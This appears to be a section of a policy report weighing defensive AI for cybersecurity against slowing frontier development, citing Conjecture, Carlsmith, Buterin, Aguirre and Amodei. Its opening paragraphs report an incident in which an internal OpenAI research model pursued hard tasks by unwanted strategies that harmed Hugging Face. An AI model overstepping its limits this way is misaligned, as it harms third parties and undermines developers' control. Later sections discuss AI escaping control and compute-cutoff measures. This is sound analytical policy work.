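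OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised a full technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that models trying to solve hard tasks had used strategies their developers didn't want. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

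This harm came directly from developing and testing such skill, before any attacker had the model. Neither dual use nor spillover covers it, since no criminal was involved and the damage didn't depend on the pace of AI. Anyone planning to train a stronger model for defense therefore has to count accidents during development as well. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often they will happen, and stronger isolation may make them rarer.

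Brockman uses the same incident as evidence for urgency, calling it a glimpse of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months. This forecast is plausible if open-weight models stay no further behind the leading models than they are now. But the incident demonstrated what an unreleased model inside a leading laboratory could do, not what existing attackers can. It also weakens the third premise, which relies on careful developers, since Brockman concedes that OpenAI had underestimated its models' abilities in real attacks.

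The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses, along with details of the attack for others to study. If defenders used that computing power to run existing models, it would repair some of the damage without adding much to general AI progress.

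### What a small acceleration costs

Years before these programs began, the AI safety company Conjecture argued against the fourth premise in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture argues that anyone who thinks AI beyond human control has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should see speeding up public progress toward general AI as plainly bad. It grants that doing so might sometimes be necessary, but says a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify it.

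In the essay, Conjecture replies to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had defended work on training models with human feedback. Christiano thought that others would have done this work anyway and that safety research contributed only a small part of total progress. Conjecture answers that researchers often overlook obvious improvements for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason in steps, which a small circle of people knew about for a few years before laboratories began training models to do it.

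Conjecture also argues that a small gain now has large effects later because progress is exponential, but this is only partly right. If capability doubles every year, the difference in capability with and without a one-time 5% gain grows over time, but every later level arrives log₂(1.05) years, or about 26 days, sooner, whether the gain comes early or late.

The argument works better if AI speeds up its own development. If the rate of growth rises in proportion to capability, the same 5% gain removes about 5% of the time left before progress becomes explosive. That would be 52 days if the gain came three years before that point, and 17 days if it came one year before. Early accelerations would then matter more, as Conjecture says.

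Small accelerations also add up when many people excuse them. The small patch-checking project in case A advanced the frontier by only about four hours, but a hundred such projects would advance it by about 18 days if their contributions didn't overlap. A funder with a large portfolio should consider the total acceleration from all its projects.

Christiano's other argument was about overhang, or ability that a model has but nobody has yet drawn out. He worried that leaving it untapped would slow progress now and cause a more abrupt jump later. Conjecture replies that drawing out this ability is just another way of advancing AI. This is a problem for defenders who choose an older model with a better scaffold, since the scaffold draws out such ability. It is another reason to keep the scaffold specific to security.

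Conjecture's most convincing argument is about incentives. People can gain money and prestige by finding reasons to advance AI, and a single group can act on those reasons without anyone else's agreement. In 2026 the companies warning about attacks also sold the models they recommended. Their warnings may be right, but outsiders should want stronger evidence for advice to train the next model than for advice to fix software.

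### Whether careful developers have to race

The third premise compares a careful developer's model with a rival's, as if one of them must race. Carlsmith questions this assumption in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The essay shows that when losing control of AI could kill everyone, including the winner, competition isn't necessarily the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

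In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To compare the outcomes, this report assigns its own illustrative values of 0 to extinction, 1 to a surviving world led by your country, and 0.5 to one led by the rival. If neither side rushes, the surviving world is worth 0.75, halfway between the two.

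| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You race and win | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You hold back | 0.20 | 0.675 |

Each side does best by doing what the other does, whether that is racing or holding back. With these risks, holding back together is better for a side than racing alone, unless it considers a world led by its rival less than about 11% as good as one it leads itself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Because each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, announcing that the rival will surely race can help make it true.

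Carlsmith doesn't claim that real governments are in this position. A leader who doesn't believe AI could escape control may race anyway, and a country can misjudge what its rival is doing. He also lists ways that restraint could backfire, such as concentrating power, giving authoritarian governments an advantage or provoking a political backlash. He still wants governments to build the ability to slow down, even if they don't use it yet.

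Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, notes that people who dismiss slowing down as too hard rarely apply the same standard to the alternative, which is to design safe versions of extremely powerful machines before anyone else builds dangerous ones. It isn't obvious that coordinating to slow down is harder than that.

### When there may be only a few years

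If superintelligence is near, even very good defensive programs may not finish in time. The critics Buterin answers in *d/acc* think human-level general AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. They conclude that people must also "slow down the bad" through regulation.

Buterin's first answer is legal liability for harm, mainly for users, with some for the companies that offer or develop models. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, which would give every company with a large computer network a reason to secure it. This would encourage spending on defense without requiring a stronger model. But nobody can collect damages after a sufficiently large disaster, and governments would probably exempt their own militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of such a disaster.

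If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approvals would cover all the chips or none, so no country could exempt its own.

Better algorithms would gradually offset such a cut. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Epoch AI estimated, developers would make up for a 90% cut in about 15 months and a 99% cut in about 31. In practice it would take longer, because researchers also need chips to find better algorithms. A delay of one or two years is therefore realistic, and Buterin himself calls both measures "temporary stopgaps".

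The cut would also hurt defenders. They couldn't keep thousands of frontier agents searching for flaws if most of the chips stopped, and an all-or-nothing system couldn't exempt them. But Buterin would leave consumer hardware alone, so defenders could still run small models. That makes small models and efficient scaffolds more valuable as preparation for a time when nobody can use large models.

### Keeping the tools without the general agents

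Others would stop only the most dangerous kind of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would enforce this partly by limiting the computing power used to train and run models. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of those three traits. Buterin similarly prefers tools that respond closely to a person over agents that act on their own.

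This position suits much of biological defense. Air filters, DNA screening and models like METAGENE-1 would still be allowed under such a limit. It suits software security less well, because the best results now come from general models that plan, write code and work for hours with little supervision. If defenders had to give up all such models, they would lose real protection, while attackers could keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

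A limit on new training would hinder defenders much less than a ban on existing agents. They could keep today's general models and use them to train narrow ones, as VulnLLM-R did. The limit would still be hard to define, because a scaffold can turn a model that answers questions into one that acts for days. Regulators would therefore have to examine whole systems, not only the models inside them.

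### Defending while slowing down

It is possible to support both AI for defense and a slowdown, as OpenAI's October blueprint does. The blueprint proposes equipping defenders before strong attack skills become widely available. It also supports pacing frontier AI development through joint action by laboratories and through government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring. It gives detailed proposals only for cybersecurity and promises those for pacing "soon".

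In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A wait of this kind could suit defenders well, because it would restrict a developer's use of a new model in its own research while still letting it offer the model to people fixing software. Maintainers would have about 90 days, the customary repair period, to use the model to find flaws before it began speeding up the development of its successor.

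How much of its lead a developer loses by waiting depends on its rivals. If open-weight developers are four months behind and keep their pace while the leaders make no progress for three months, the lead shrinks to one month. In practice it would shrink less, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Carlsmith calls waiting voluntarily "burning a lead", and a company can do it only as long as its lead lasts. A law covering every American laboratory would remove much of the competitive pressure within the country, but not the pressure from China.

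Some people reject the whole approach. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Large companies can absorb the cost of assessments more easily than small ones. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, though the leading companies would still have an interest in how regulators wrote it.

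Saxe thinks trying to stop capabilities from spreading is hopeless because it would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Buterin also opposes slowing technology as a general policy, although he accepts emergency limits on AI. Their objections apply most strongly to a long, worldwide halt. A delay of two or three months would need less cooperation, and companies could still use the best available models to fix weak passwords, outdated software and other old problems that let attackers in, which is what Saxe most wants.
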